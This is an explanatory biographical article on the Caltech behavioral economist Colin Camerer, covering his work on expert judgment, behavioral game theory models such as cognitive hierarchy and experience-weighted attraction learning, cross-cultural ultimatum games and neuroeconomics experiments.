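# Colin Camerer: his career, his work on games and the brain, and how he came to write about artificial intelligence

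## How did Camerer become a behavioral economist, and what posts has he held?

Colin Camerer (born 1959) is an American behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He is the Robert Kirby Professor of Behavioral Economics and, since 2017, has directed the T&C Chen Center for Social and Decision Neuroscience there. He helped found behavioral game theory, which models how people actually play strategic games, and neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain produces economic choices. According to his official Caltech profile, *Colin F. Camerer*, his recent research is on habits and visual salience, which is how strongly something draws the eye. He began by studying how well experts predict.

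*Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (Camerer, 2019) defines behavioral economics as the study of natural limits on computation, willpower and self-interest, and of what those limits imply for economic analysis. These limits are relative to the rational-choice model, which assumes that people rank all options consistently and choose the best one they can afford. To rank all options, a person has to be able to weigh even the safety of a smoke alarm against the annoyance of one that goes off too often, an example Camerer gave in *Colin Camerer on the Neuroscience of Economic Thinking* (Carroll, 2026). He told Carroll that he regards full rationality as a limiting case. A person with extraordinary experience might come close to it, such as a wine expert who has tasted a great deal and ignores what the crowd is drinking.

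### Johns Hopkins and Chicago

Camerer started in mathematics and physics at Johns Hopkins University and also studied psychology. He told Fazio in *Colin Camerer*, an interview for the Wharton Neuroscience Initiative, that physics had no people in it, psychology had too little math, and economics was a mixture of the two. After a BA in quantitative studies, he earned an MBA in finance (1979) and a PhD in behavioral decision theory (1981) at the University of Chicago's business school.

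Chicago in the late 1970s was a stronghold of the rational-choice model, but its business school was also one of the few where psychologists were working on an alternative. In their view, people were neither perfectly rational nor stupid, and human limits were regular enough to model. Camerer told Bowmaker (2012), in *Interview with Colin F. Camerer*, that it seemed to him only a matter of time before economists softened the standard model and added parameters to it.

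Camerer's thesis advisers came from the psychological side. Hillel Einhorn was a candid New Yorker who had studied industrial psychology, and Robin Hogarth was a Scottish former accountant. Camerer admired their persistence. They met over coffee every day to share what they had thought of since the day before, and they kept working on an important topic until they had something new to say about it.

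Camerer also learned from Eugene Fama, the finance professor best known for arguing that market prices already reflect available information. He had worked through Fama's *Foundations of Finance* in college, when the book was new. He told Bowmaker that he now disagrees with Fama about most topics but still admires the way Fama worked, with good ideas, great tenacity and data he had collected himself.

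### The thesis on expert judgment

Camerer's thesis, "The Validity and Utility of Expert Judgment", took up a dispute that psychologists had been having since 1954. That year Paul Meehl, a practicing clinician at Minnesota with an interest in statistics, published a short book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert looks over the facts of a case and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, which applies a fixed formula to measured variables. Meehl collected every study he could find that tested both against actual outcomes, 22 in all. In each of them, as Camerer retells it, the formula did at least as well as the average clinician. Few clinicians outperformed the formulas, although psychologists had expected experienced ones to.

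Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula with a handful of variables can do better than a trained person because people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at adding it up. In one of his examples, taken from Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features, and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did.

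A formula of this kind needs records of how past cases turned out, and often nobody has them. Judgmental bootstrapping is a way around the problem (the name has nothing to do with bootstrap resampling in statistics). Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, sets out the procedure. An analyst picks a set of cases and a few measured cues for each, and the expert makes a prediction for every case. The analyst then runs a regression with the expert's predictions, in place of real outcomes, as the thing to explain:

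Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Here Y′ is the expert's forecast, the X's are the cues, and the b's are the weights the expert seems to have put on them. The analyst then replaces the expert with the formula. The formula contains no knowledge of the outcome beyond what the expert had. Its one advantage is that the same facts always produce the same forecast.

Dawes tried this on admissions to the psychology PhD program at the University of Oregon. The students had entered between 1964 and 1967, and in the spring of 1969 the faculty rated how well they had done, from 5 for outstanding down to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with the faculty ratings, and a formula fitted to the committee's judgments correlated .25. Dawes then made a third prediction without using the committee's judgments. He took each student's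 Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their undergraduate college, put the three on a common scale, and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated .48 with the faculty ratings. Squaring the correlations shows that the committee's ratings accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in how well students did, and the simple sum for about 23 percent.

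The sample was poor. All 111 students had been admitted, because nobody could track down the rejected applicants and see how they would have done, and this kind of selection compresses the range of scores. Some of the faculty who rated the students had probably also judged their applications, as Camerer points out, and may have wanted to be consistent. Dawes noted in a footnote that the committee's .19 rests on only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With 23 cases, a 95 percent confidence interval around .19 runs from roughly −.24 to .56, which includes the .48.

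The Oregon result alone therefore proves little, but the case is stronger because the same ordering keeps recurring. Dawes compared the result with four others, and the figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
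| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Bootstrapping predicts better than the judges in every row, but the results for random weights are evidence against the idea that it works by distilling the expert's wisdom. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan chose those weights at random, except that they gave each variable a sensible direction. On average, the random weights predicted about as well as the weights taken from the experts, and equal weights did better than both. The experts' useful knowledge seems to have been which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

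When Camerer began working on bootstrapping, its success was well documented, but nobody had tied general conditions for it to the results across studies. He did so in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), an article from the same year as his thesis, and concluded that the method will improve judgments slightly "under almost any realistic task conditions". An analyst with no outcome data can therefore use it and still expect a small gain.

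A little algebra shows why the gain is so common. Split each judgment into the part that the formula reproduces and a leftover part, the residual. Let R be the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula, v the formula's correlation with the outcome, and u the residual's correlation with the outcome. The expert's own correlation with the outcome is then

R·v + √(1 − R²)·u

If the residual is unrelated to the outcome, u is zero and the expert scores R times v, which is less than v whenever the formula has some validity and reproduces the judgments imperfectly. According to Armstrong's summary, R was .78 across 384 applicants at Oregon, and .78 times .25 is .195. That is almost exactly the committee's score, though some of the agreement is luck because the samples differ. The expert outscores the formula only if the residual contains a fair amount of information about the outcome.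 When R is .8, u has to be more than a third of v.

Armstrong found eleven direct comparisons between bootstrapping and expert judgment, of which bootstrapping won eight, tied two and lost one. The loss came from a study of the Israeli military, in which 116 interviewers rated conscripts' chances of success and the researchers checked the ratings against later disciplinary trouble. The interviewers' ratings correlated .230 with that outcome and the formulas' .216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, which is a poor predictor of staying out of trouble. The formulas gave credit for it every time, so their consistency did not help.

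Camerer's thesis studied the residual in bootstrapping, the part of an expert's judgments that a formula modeling them fails to reproduce. This residual was usually explained as noise, because the expert was tired, for example, or had just seen an unusually strong candidate. That explanation can be checked by having the same expert judge the same cases twice, since noise will not repeat itself. In the few studies that reported both the size of the residual and the consistency of repeated judgments, Camerer found that only about 40 percent of the residual variance was noise.

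The remaining 60 percent is something that experts do repeatedly and that a weighted sum of the cues misses. This is a somewhat more flattering picture of experts than the one Meehl's successors had drawn, but Camerer adds that this part of the judgment may be uncorrelated with outcomes. If it mostly is, the thesis and the article are compatible, because experts are steadier than the formula makes them look, but dropping their residuals still improves the forecast.

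Whether the stable part is worth keeping seems to depend on the job. Camerer cites a 1990 study by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch of managers who forecast product sales and coupon redemptions. There the residuals correlated about .30 with what happened, and averaging the managers' forecasts with a statistical model's gave substantially better predictions than the model alone. An expert may also notice what Meehl called a broken-leg cue, a decisive fact that the formula has no variable for. (In Armstrong's version the leg belongs to a racehorse.)

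*The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, a later chapter by Camerer and Johnson (1991), examines the less encouraging possibility. As Hambrick (1998) summarizes it, experts often rely on configural rules, in which the weight of one fact depends on another, such as "consider the applicant if grades and test scores are both high". Such rules are easy to apply and make good stories. Six variables form fifteen pairs, so some pair will account for almost any single case, and the expert then applies the rule to cases where it fails. This habit would produce a stable residual with little predictive value. Camerer and Johnson also concluded that in some fields training improves prediction while years of professional experience do not.

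Decades later, Camerer linked these findings to machine learning. He says he has never persuaded a graduate admissions committee, at Pennsylvania or at Caltech, to compute statistical ratings, even to screen out applicants who were almost certain to be rejected.

### From Northwestern to Caltech

A summer as an analyst at JPMorgan helped Camerer decide on an academic career; he found the work interesting but had to get up early and wear a tie. His first post was at Northwestern University's business school (1981–83), where he taught business strategy, a subject he says he did not know very well. Paul Milgrom, Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics, were in the nearby department of Managerial Economics and Decision Sciences. Game theory was hardly taught at Chicago when Camerer arrived there in 1977, but at Northwestern he met people who were developing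 it. He told Bowmaker that the theory had seemed to him to need psychology, both the limits of rationality and some role for emotions. He built his later models of strategic play on that idea.

He moved to the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 1983 and joined its Decision Sciences group, a mix of psychologists and operations researchers. He told Fazio that business students suited him because they want to know what they can use, which forces a teacher to be practical. From 1991 to 1994 he was back at Chicago as a professor of strategy and behavioral science.

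The sources disagree on when Camerer received his BA and when he left Wharton. The MacArthur Foundation's *Colin Camerer* (2013) gives 1976 and 1989, while Camerer's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) gives 1977 and 1991. Wharton promoted him to associate professor in 1989, which probably explains the earlier departure date.

Camerer visited Caltech in 1987 and joined its faculty in 1994 as Axline Professor of Business Economics. He has held the Kirby chair since 2008. In 2010 he estimated that the social science faculty had about 25 people, too few to cover every field, so the group concentrated on microeconomic theory, experiments and neuroeconomics and did almost no macroeconomics. He told Bowmaker that the school's mission was to do innovative, technically difficult and interdisciplinary work that could eventually lead to engineering. He also had neuroscientists nearby, and from about 2003 he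 was measuring brain activity as well as choices.

### Honors

The Econometric Society, which promotes the use of mathematics and statistics in economics, elected Camerer a fellow in December 1999, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences did so in 2003. The academy's *Colin F. Camerer* describes him as a pioneer of behavioral economics who first studied decision biases. He was president of the Economic Science Association, the professional society for experimental economists, from 2001 to 2003 and of the Society for Neuroeconomics in 2005–06.

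His best-known award is the 2013 MacArthur Fellowship, which paid $625,000 over five years with no conditions on its use. The MacArthur Foundation cited his skill at designing experiments that test economists' predictions, his part in founding behavioral game theory and his leadership in neuroeconomics. According to Caltech's *Colin Camerer Named MacArthur Fellow*, he planned to spend the research share of the money on replicating earlier studies, which is hard to fund, and on continuing a project on the neural basis of price bubbles while federal budget cuts held up its grant. In February 2019 the Stockholm School of Economics gave him an honorary doctorate at a ceremony recorded in its *Installation of new professors and conferment of doctoral degrees* (2019).

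## What did he show about how people play strategic games?

The game theory that Camerer encountered at Northwestern rests on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It assumes that players choose the best response to what they believe the others will do, and that those beliefs are correct. Camerer's best-known model of games keeps the first assumption for most players but drops the second, because someone playing a game for the first time has little basis for predicting what strangers will do.

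In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone else picked 100, nobody should guess more than 67. If everyone sees that, nobody should guess more than 45, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only equilibrium. Yet Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that the average guess in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, so a player who guesses 0 will usually lose. When the same group plays repeatedly, the average moves close to 0, so equilibrium describes later rounds better than early ones.

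In some other games, equilibrium theory predicts behavior well the first time people play. In an entry game, players decide simultaneously, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Roughly the right number enter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had run pilot experiments on this game, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Any replacement for equilibrium theory therefore has to explain its successes too.

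Camerer surveyed experiments on strategic games in his 2003 book *Behavioral Game Theory*. Until shortly before then, most experimenters had documented that play in a game deviated from equilibrium, or matched it, and offered a model made for that game. In a similarly titled chapter, *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong argued for models with one or two free parameters that apply to any game. They thought that without such models, nobody could know whether a general theory would fail.

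### Thinking a few steps ahead

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players reason a limited number of steps, and each is overconfident, believing that the others reason fewer. Step-0 players do not think about their opponents and choose at random. Step-1 players choose the best response to step-0 players, step-2 players choose the best response to a mixture of step-0 and step-1 players, and so on.

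The share of players at step k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Its one parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps. The formula follows from assuming that each extra step strains working memory, so that the ratio of k-step players to those one step below falls in proportion to 1/k. If τ is 1.5, about 22 percent of players are at step 0, 33 percent at step 1, 25 percent at step 2, 13 percent at step 3 and 7 percent higher up. A player at step k knows the relative proportions of everyone below and rescales them to add up to one:

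g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

In a large group playing the guessing game, step-0 players average 50, so step-1 players guess two-thirds of that, 33.3. Step-2 players take the shares of step-0 and step-1 players, 22 and 33 percent, and rescale them to 40 and 60 percent. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guess 26.7. Step-3 players guess 23.9. Further steps lower the guess only to about 22, because in this model players who think more steps predict the group's average more accurately, and that average is far above 0. The model predicts an average of about 33.5 over all players, and two-thirds of that is 22.3.

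The value of 1.5 is a rounded summary. In 24 samples of players in guessing games, the best-fitting τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 (1.61 appears as the median in the paper's introduction). Across 60 other kinds of games, the median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Groups of players also differed a good deal, as these guessing-game samples show.

| Players | Number | Average guess | Estimated τ |
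|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Caltech's board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Entrants in newspaper contests | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Camerer and his co-authors chose each τ to match that group's average, so the match on averages is not evidence for the model. The spread of guesses is better evidence because they did not use it to choose τ. The predicted and actual spreads had a correlation of .72 across the samples.

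The model also explains why total entry in entry games rises roughly in line with the size of the market, a result that can seem like magic. Half the step-0 players enter whatever the market's size. Step-1 players expect half the field to enter, so they enter only if there is room for more than half. With τ at 1.5, step-2 players expect 20 percent of the field to enter a market with room for less than half, and 80 percent to enter a larger one. They enter when there is room for 20 to 50 percent, or for more than 80 percent, which fills gaps that the others leave. Players at higher steps smooth out the pattern further. The random entrants still leave small markets a little too full and large ones a little too empty, as experimenters also find.

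Camerer and colleagues also used five sets of games to compute how much more a player would have earned by responding to a theory's forecast than the subjects actually earned. They expressed this as a share of the gain possible for a player who knew how everyone else would choose. Responding to the hierarchy model's forecasts, with τ estimated from the other four sets, would have captured between 17 and 71 percent of that gain. Using Nash equilibrium forecasts instead would have captured at most 39 percent, and would have reduced earnings in one set.

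The model fails in some games. In three of the thirteen games in one set, many players chose the equilibrium strategy although no number of thinking steps leads to it, and the researchers left those games out when they estimated a common τ for the set. The model also predicts the two-player guessing game poorly. The lower number always wins in that game, so anyone who thinks even one step should choose 0. More people choose 0 than in three-player games, but far fewer than the model predicts.

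### What bargainers look at

Choices alone are weak evidence of how people reason, since different reasoning can lead to the same choice. Camerer told Bowmaker that if people are not looking at a piece of information, they cannot be obeying a theory that requires it. From the late 1980s, he and his colleagues used this idea in experiments that hid the payoffs in boxes on a computer screen. Players had to open the boxes with a mouse, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened, in what order and for how long.

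Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, applied the method to bargaining over a sum of money in up to three rounds. One player proposes a division. If the other player rejects it, the sum shrinks and that player makes the next proposal. According to Vincent Crawford's *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, the researchers changed the sums and partners from game to game, which kept players from learning or building relationships.

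Backward induction solves such a game from the end. Suppose the sums are $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25. Whoever proposes in the last round can keep almost all of the $1.25. The second-round proposer must therefore offer that player $1.25 out of $2.50, which leaves $1.25. So the first proposer should offer $1.25 and keep $3.75. A player has to look at the later sums to work this out.

The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium offer. The recorded searches showed that players looked ahead only to a limited extent, and those who spent more time on the later sums tended to make different offers.

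An offer of $2.11 could also come from a wish to be fair, or from fear that the other player would reject an unfair offer. The experimenters therefore had some people bargain with robots, after making sure these people knew the robots would play the equilibrium strategy. In the working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues report that people offered the robots $1.84 on average, and $1.22 after being taught backward induction. The ordinary offer was 86 cents above equilibrium. Playing against robots removed 27 cents of that gap, and instruction removed the rest. Limited computation seems to explain about two-thirds of the gap, and social motives the remainder.

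When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers settled halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. Higher stakes do not seem to prevent failures of backward induction either. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants play a sequential game that backward induction can solve (*High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, 2022).

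### Fairness in 15 small-scale societies

The ultimatum game isolates the social side of bargaining because players need to look ahead very little. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. But university students usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject very low offers.

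Most of that evidence came from students in industrial societies, so it could not show whether such fairness was universal. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich had found unusually low offers among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Camerer, Henrich and five others wrote *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), which Bowmaker lists among Camerer's most-cited articles. It reports what happened when field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and small farmers, for stakes worth a day's wages or more.

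Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although most of the offers were low. Some players among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. The researchers connected these rejections with a local custom that accepting a large gift creates a debt.

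People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the societies. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. These two factors accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in offers between societies, while age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation within them. Fifteen societies is a small sample for a regression, and the researchers had to rank the societies on both factors by judgment, so the evidence that offers varied is stronger than the evidence for why they did.

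### Learning from experience

The cognitive hierarchy model describes how people play a game the first time. When a group plays again, guesses fall toward 0, which the model does not cover. Economists in the 1990s had two rival explanations for this change. In reinforcement learning, people repeat choices that have worked well. In belief learning, they track what others do, predict the next move and respond to it.

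Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, showed that both are special cases of a single rule. Each strategy j has an attraction A_j, which the player updates after every round t:

A_j(t) = [φ · N(t−1) · A_j(t−1) + w_j · π_j(t)] / N(t)

N(t) = ρ · N(t−1) + 1

Here π_j(t) is what strategy j earned, or would have earned, given what the others did. The weight w_j is 1 for the strategy the player actually chose and δ (delta) for all the others, so δ measures how much people learn from payoffs they missed. φ (phi) is the share of an old attraction that survives into the next round. It is low if people forget quickly, or if they discard old information because the situation is changing. N is the weight of accumulated experience, and ρ (rho) controls how fast that weight decays. A last parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly differences in attraction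 affect the next choice:

P_j(t+1) = e^(λ·A_j(t)) / Σ_k e^(λ·A_k(t))

Suppose a player earns $2 in a round and sees that another strategy would have earned $6. If δ is 0, the $2 reinforces the chosen strategy and the other strategy gets no reinforcement. If δ is 1, the other strategy is reinforced by the full $6, and if δ is 0.5, by $3.

Setting both δ and ρ to 0 produces reinforcement learning. N stays at 1, and each attraction is a running total of the rewards the player received from that strategy, with older rewards discounted by φ each round. Setting δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ produces belief learning. Each attraction is then a weighted average of what the strategy would have earned against the others' past moves. This average equals the strategy's expected payoff for a player who predicts the others' next moves from their past ones, giving recent rounds the most weight.

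Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of each of three data sets and used them to predict the rest. δ was generally around .50, so people learned from missed payoffs, but only about half as much as from real ones. φ was between about .8 and 1, and ρ varied from 0 to φ. The combined rule generally did better than both special cases, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the chapter on behavioral game theory, Camerer and colleagues report that they and others had estimated the model on about 40 data sets. The model often predicted better than the special cases, except in games whose equilibrium requires players to randomize, where reinforcement did equally well.

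### Do the parameters carry over to new games?

Testing a model on held-out data guards against choosing one that fits only because it is flexible. But the main objection to experience-weighted attraction is that its best parameters differ between games, and held-out tests don't resolve that. Estimates from 20 data sets were scattered over much of the possible range, so someone predicting play in an unfamiliar game would not know which values to use.

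In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong responded by fixing some parameters and computing others from the player's experience, which left only λ to be estimated. φ, for instance, falls when an opponent does something surprising. If the opponent makes the same move nine times and then switches, φ drops to 0.19, and the player discards most of what the earlier rounds had taught. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, they tested the simpler version on seven games and found that it predicted behavior in new games as well as the original did.

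The reply for the hierarchy model is less complete. About half of the guessing-game samples are statistically compatible with a τ of 1.5. In four of the five sets of games, values estimated on some games predicted play in the others with much less error than Nash equilibrium did. In the fifth set, the entry games, the mean squared errors were almost the same, at 0.0046 for the hierarchy model and 0.0049 for equilibrium. Camerer and his co-authors suggest that people take more steps of thinking when the benefit is larger. In one guessing game, τ was about twice as high when the stakes were four times as large. This is only a suggestion about what determines τ, and the model itself still takes τ as given.

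In an outside test, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had online workers play 200 new games with randomly drawn payoffs and three strategies for each player, then compared how often different methods wrongly predicted a player's choice. Camerer reports the error rates in his chapter on artificial intelligence.

| Method | Error | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.6667 | 0% |
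| Uniform Nash | 0.4722 | 51% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.3159 | 92% |
| Machine-learned rule | 0.2984 | 97% |
| Best possible | 0.2869 | 100% |

The last column shows what Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, calls completeness. It is the reduction in error compared with random guessing, divided by the largest possible reduction. Completeness is (0.6667 − 0.3159) / (0.6667 − 0.2869), or 92 percent, for the hierarchy model and 97 percent for the machine-learned rule. (The table printed in Camerer's chapter reverses the endpoints, with 1 for guessing and 0 for the best possible.) The hierarchy model still mispredicts almost a third of choices. Even a forecaster who knew how often people chose each strategy would mispredict 29 percent, because people facing the same game make different choices.

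This is a strong result for a model with one main parameter, but the model's accuracy may come more from step-1 thinking than from the higher steps of the hierarchy. In data from earlier laboratory games, the best simple decision tree that Fudenberg and Liang's algorithm found was exactly the step-1 rule, which mispredicted 38.4 percent of choices. More elaborate trees still mispredicted 36.5 percent. Camerer adds that the hierarchy model did less well in other analyses, and that allowing for risk aversion improved it substantially.

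According to Liang, she and Fudenberg looked at the games in which the algorithm was right and the step-1 model was wrong, and saw that people were avoiding risky strategies. When risk aversion was added to the step-1 model, it predicted as well as the algorithm. They also trained an algorithm to find games on which the plain step-1 model would fail. The model did fail on those games, though people's choices still followed a consistent pattern.

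Liang cites a harder test of experience-weighted attraction, a 2022 study by Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita of a repeated game with a complicated randomizing equilibrium. The model achieved only about 30 percent of the possible improvement. Players were sorting their actions into two classes and avoiding repetition within a class. The model matched the best machine-learning method once the researchers added this habit to it.

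Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, tested the same family of models on people and large language models (LLMs). They used data from 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents, and had four LLMs play under matching conditions. A version of experience-weighted attraction with a memory of recent rounds predicted both people and LLMs much better than equilibrium, which here means choosing at random. But in every case, the best predictions came from programs the researchers found with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve code.

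For both people and LLMs, the simplest of the programs that fitted well tracked an opponent's past moves without allowing for the opponent doing the same, which is step-1 thinking. The program for people counted only how often the opponent had made each move. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 also tracked how each move depended on earlier ones, which may be why these three LLMs won more often than people did.

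## Why did he bring neuroscience into economics, and what did it yield?

People's choices alone could not show how they reasoned, so Camerer's bargaining experiments recorded which payoffs they looked at. Neuroeconomics extends this approach to brain activity. Camerer and the economist George Loewenstein worked with the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen to organize the field's first conference, held in Pittsburgh in 1997.

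### The case for opening the black box

In 1871 the economist William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and later economists built a theory that did not need such measurements. Revealed preference theory infers what people want from what they choose, and requires only that their choices be consistent, so that someone who chooses A over B does not later choose B over A. In *Neuroeconomics*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) argued that this approach made sense while the brain was a black box, but that neuroscientists were beginning to see inside it.

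They divided brain processes into controlled and automatic ones. Controlled processes go step by step and take effort, and people can usually explain them afterwards. Automatic processes run in parallel, with little effort and no awareness. They also divided both kinds into cognitive processes, used to answer true-or-false questions, and affective ones, which move a person to approach or avoid something. Affect includes hunger, pain and craving as well as emotions such as anger.

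| | Cognitive | Affective |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Calculating whether to refinance a house | An actor recalling a past experience in order to feel the emotion on stage |
| Automatic | Moving the hand to return a serve | Jumping when somebody says "Boo!" |

Most behavior mixes the four kinds of process in the table. When a party host holds out a plate of sushi, a guest's visual system identifies the food, and other regions give it a value that depends on hunger and on whether sushi has ever made the guest sick. Often the guest simply eats the sushi, and deliberates only if something interrupts, such as the memory of a documentary about raw fish. Standard economic theory describes the top left cell of the table, so on this view it is a theory of the deliberation that follows such interruptions.

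Economists could respond to neuroscience incrementally, by adding variables to their existing models. For example, research on addiction shows that places and objects linked with past drug use trigger craving, and an economist can include those cues in a demand function. The radical response is to ask what economics would look like if its founders had known about the brain, and to rebuild the theory from several interacting systems in the brain.

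An example from the economist Paul Romer shows why the mechanism might matter even to someone who only wants to predict choices. Two women never eat peanuts. One loves the taste but is allergic. The other has disliked peanuts since she got sick after eating them years ago, although she knows they were not the cause. Their choices look identical, but the second woman will eat peanuts if she is paid enough, and after a few tries she will enjoy them.

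Camerer later wrote that readers should treat these early papers as speculative grant proposals. He has since organized the case around three levels of description taken from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Colin Camerer: Econ's Neurovisionary*, a podcast episode from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), he explained the levels using habit as an example.

The top level is the purpose. A habit saves time when repeating an action is likely to be rewarding, as long as the person can tell when the rewards stop. A family that eats at the same restaurant every Friday needs to notice when a new chef ruins the food. The next level is the algorithm. In goal-directed mode a person compares everything on the menu, as in the rational-choice model. In habit mode the person checks only whether the reliability of the usual choice's rewards is above a threshold, and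 repeats the choice if it is. The lowest level is the mechanism in the brain, which Camerer's Caltech colleague John O'Doherty studies by scanning people as they switch between the two modes.

This account differs from the usual economic model of habit, in which doing something often makes a person want it more. In Camerer's version, habits depend on how reliable rewards are, which implies that slot machines motivate people without creating habits, a claim he calls quite controversial. He and his colleagues tested the model on supermarket purchases from a period when three big tuna brands changed their can sizes and prices, and classified shoppers as in habit mode perhaps 20 percent of the time.

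### What a scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen that follow it by a few seconds. Researchers scan people during a task and a control task, then compare the scans to see where activity changed. In 2005 Camerer and colleagues wrote that a typical scanner had a resolution of 3 millimeters and several seconds, while neural processes occur on scales of roughly 0.1 millimeters and a tenth of a second.

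A brain scan can show that activity accompanies a choice, but not that it causes the choice. To establish a cause, researchers have to disrupt the active brain region or study patients in whom it is damaged. Two teams used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, and people then accepted more low offers in the ultimatum game.

Researchers also can't tell what someone is thinking just from activity in one brain region, since a region can serve several functions. The insula, which responds to pain and disgusting smells, is active when people receive low offers in the ultimatum game, so unfairness may disgust them. But Camerer and Meghana Bhatt also found insula activity when players guessed what other players expected them to do, so the people receiving low offers may have been thinking about the proposer's expectations.

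### Making people reveal what a public good is worth

Street lighting benefits everyone nearby, including those who do not pay for it. If a town charges residents according to how much they say they value the lights, each has a reason to understate that amount. Economists had proved that when only the members of a group know how much they value something, no scheme can guarantee the right decision, cover the cost and leave every member better off.

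Ian Krajbich, Camerer, John Ledyard and Antonio Rangel got around this result in a laboratory experiment published in *Science* in 2009. They assigned participants private values for an abstract public good, scanned their brains, and had a computer guess each person's value from the scan. Each person's payment depended on both the value they reported and the computer's guess.

Even a poor guess can help. Suppose the computer is right 60 percent of the time, and anyone whose report disagrees with its guess pays $10. An honest person then pays $4 on average and a liar $6. If the organizers give everyone $4 back, honesty costs nothing on average and lying costs $2. A larger penalty can make up for less accurate guesses, but honest people then risk losing more when the computer is wrong.

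The experimenters had assigned the values, so they knew the right answers and could train the computer on them. A town doesn't know how much each resident values its street lights, so the result is far from a usable tax.

### Brain activity in a market bubble

Price bubbles are hard to study in real markets because nobody knows what an asset is truly worth. For *Irrational exuberance and neural crash warning signals during endogenous experimental market bubbles* (2014), Smith, Lohrenz and colleagues, including Camerer, ran 16 markets in which the value was known. The 320 participants traded in groups of 11 to 23. Each participant began with 100 units of currency and 6 units of a risky asset, and could trade one unit in each of 50 rounds.

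The asset paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 each round with equal probability, for an average of 0.70, while currency earned 5 percent interest. Since 14 in currency earned 0.70 in interest, an asset bought at 14 had the same average return. The experimenters also bought back every unit for 14 at the end. Even so, the median market peaked at 64.30 before crashing, and final prices were close to 14.

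Two or three traders in each market were in scanners, and 41 of them provided usable data. The researchers averaged activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards, over the previous five rounds. The price fell by more than half within the next five rounds 11.7 percent of the time when this average was in the top third for its market, compared with 2.6 percent when it was in the bottom third.

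This does not show that scans forecast crashes better than prices do, because the comparison does not hold the price constant. Accumbens activity rose and fell with the bubble, and a high price has further to fall. In a separate, more informative analysis, the researchers controlled for recent returns and for the dividend relative to the price, and higher accumbens activity still predicted stronger demand for the asset in later rounds.

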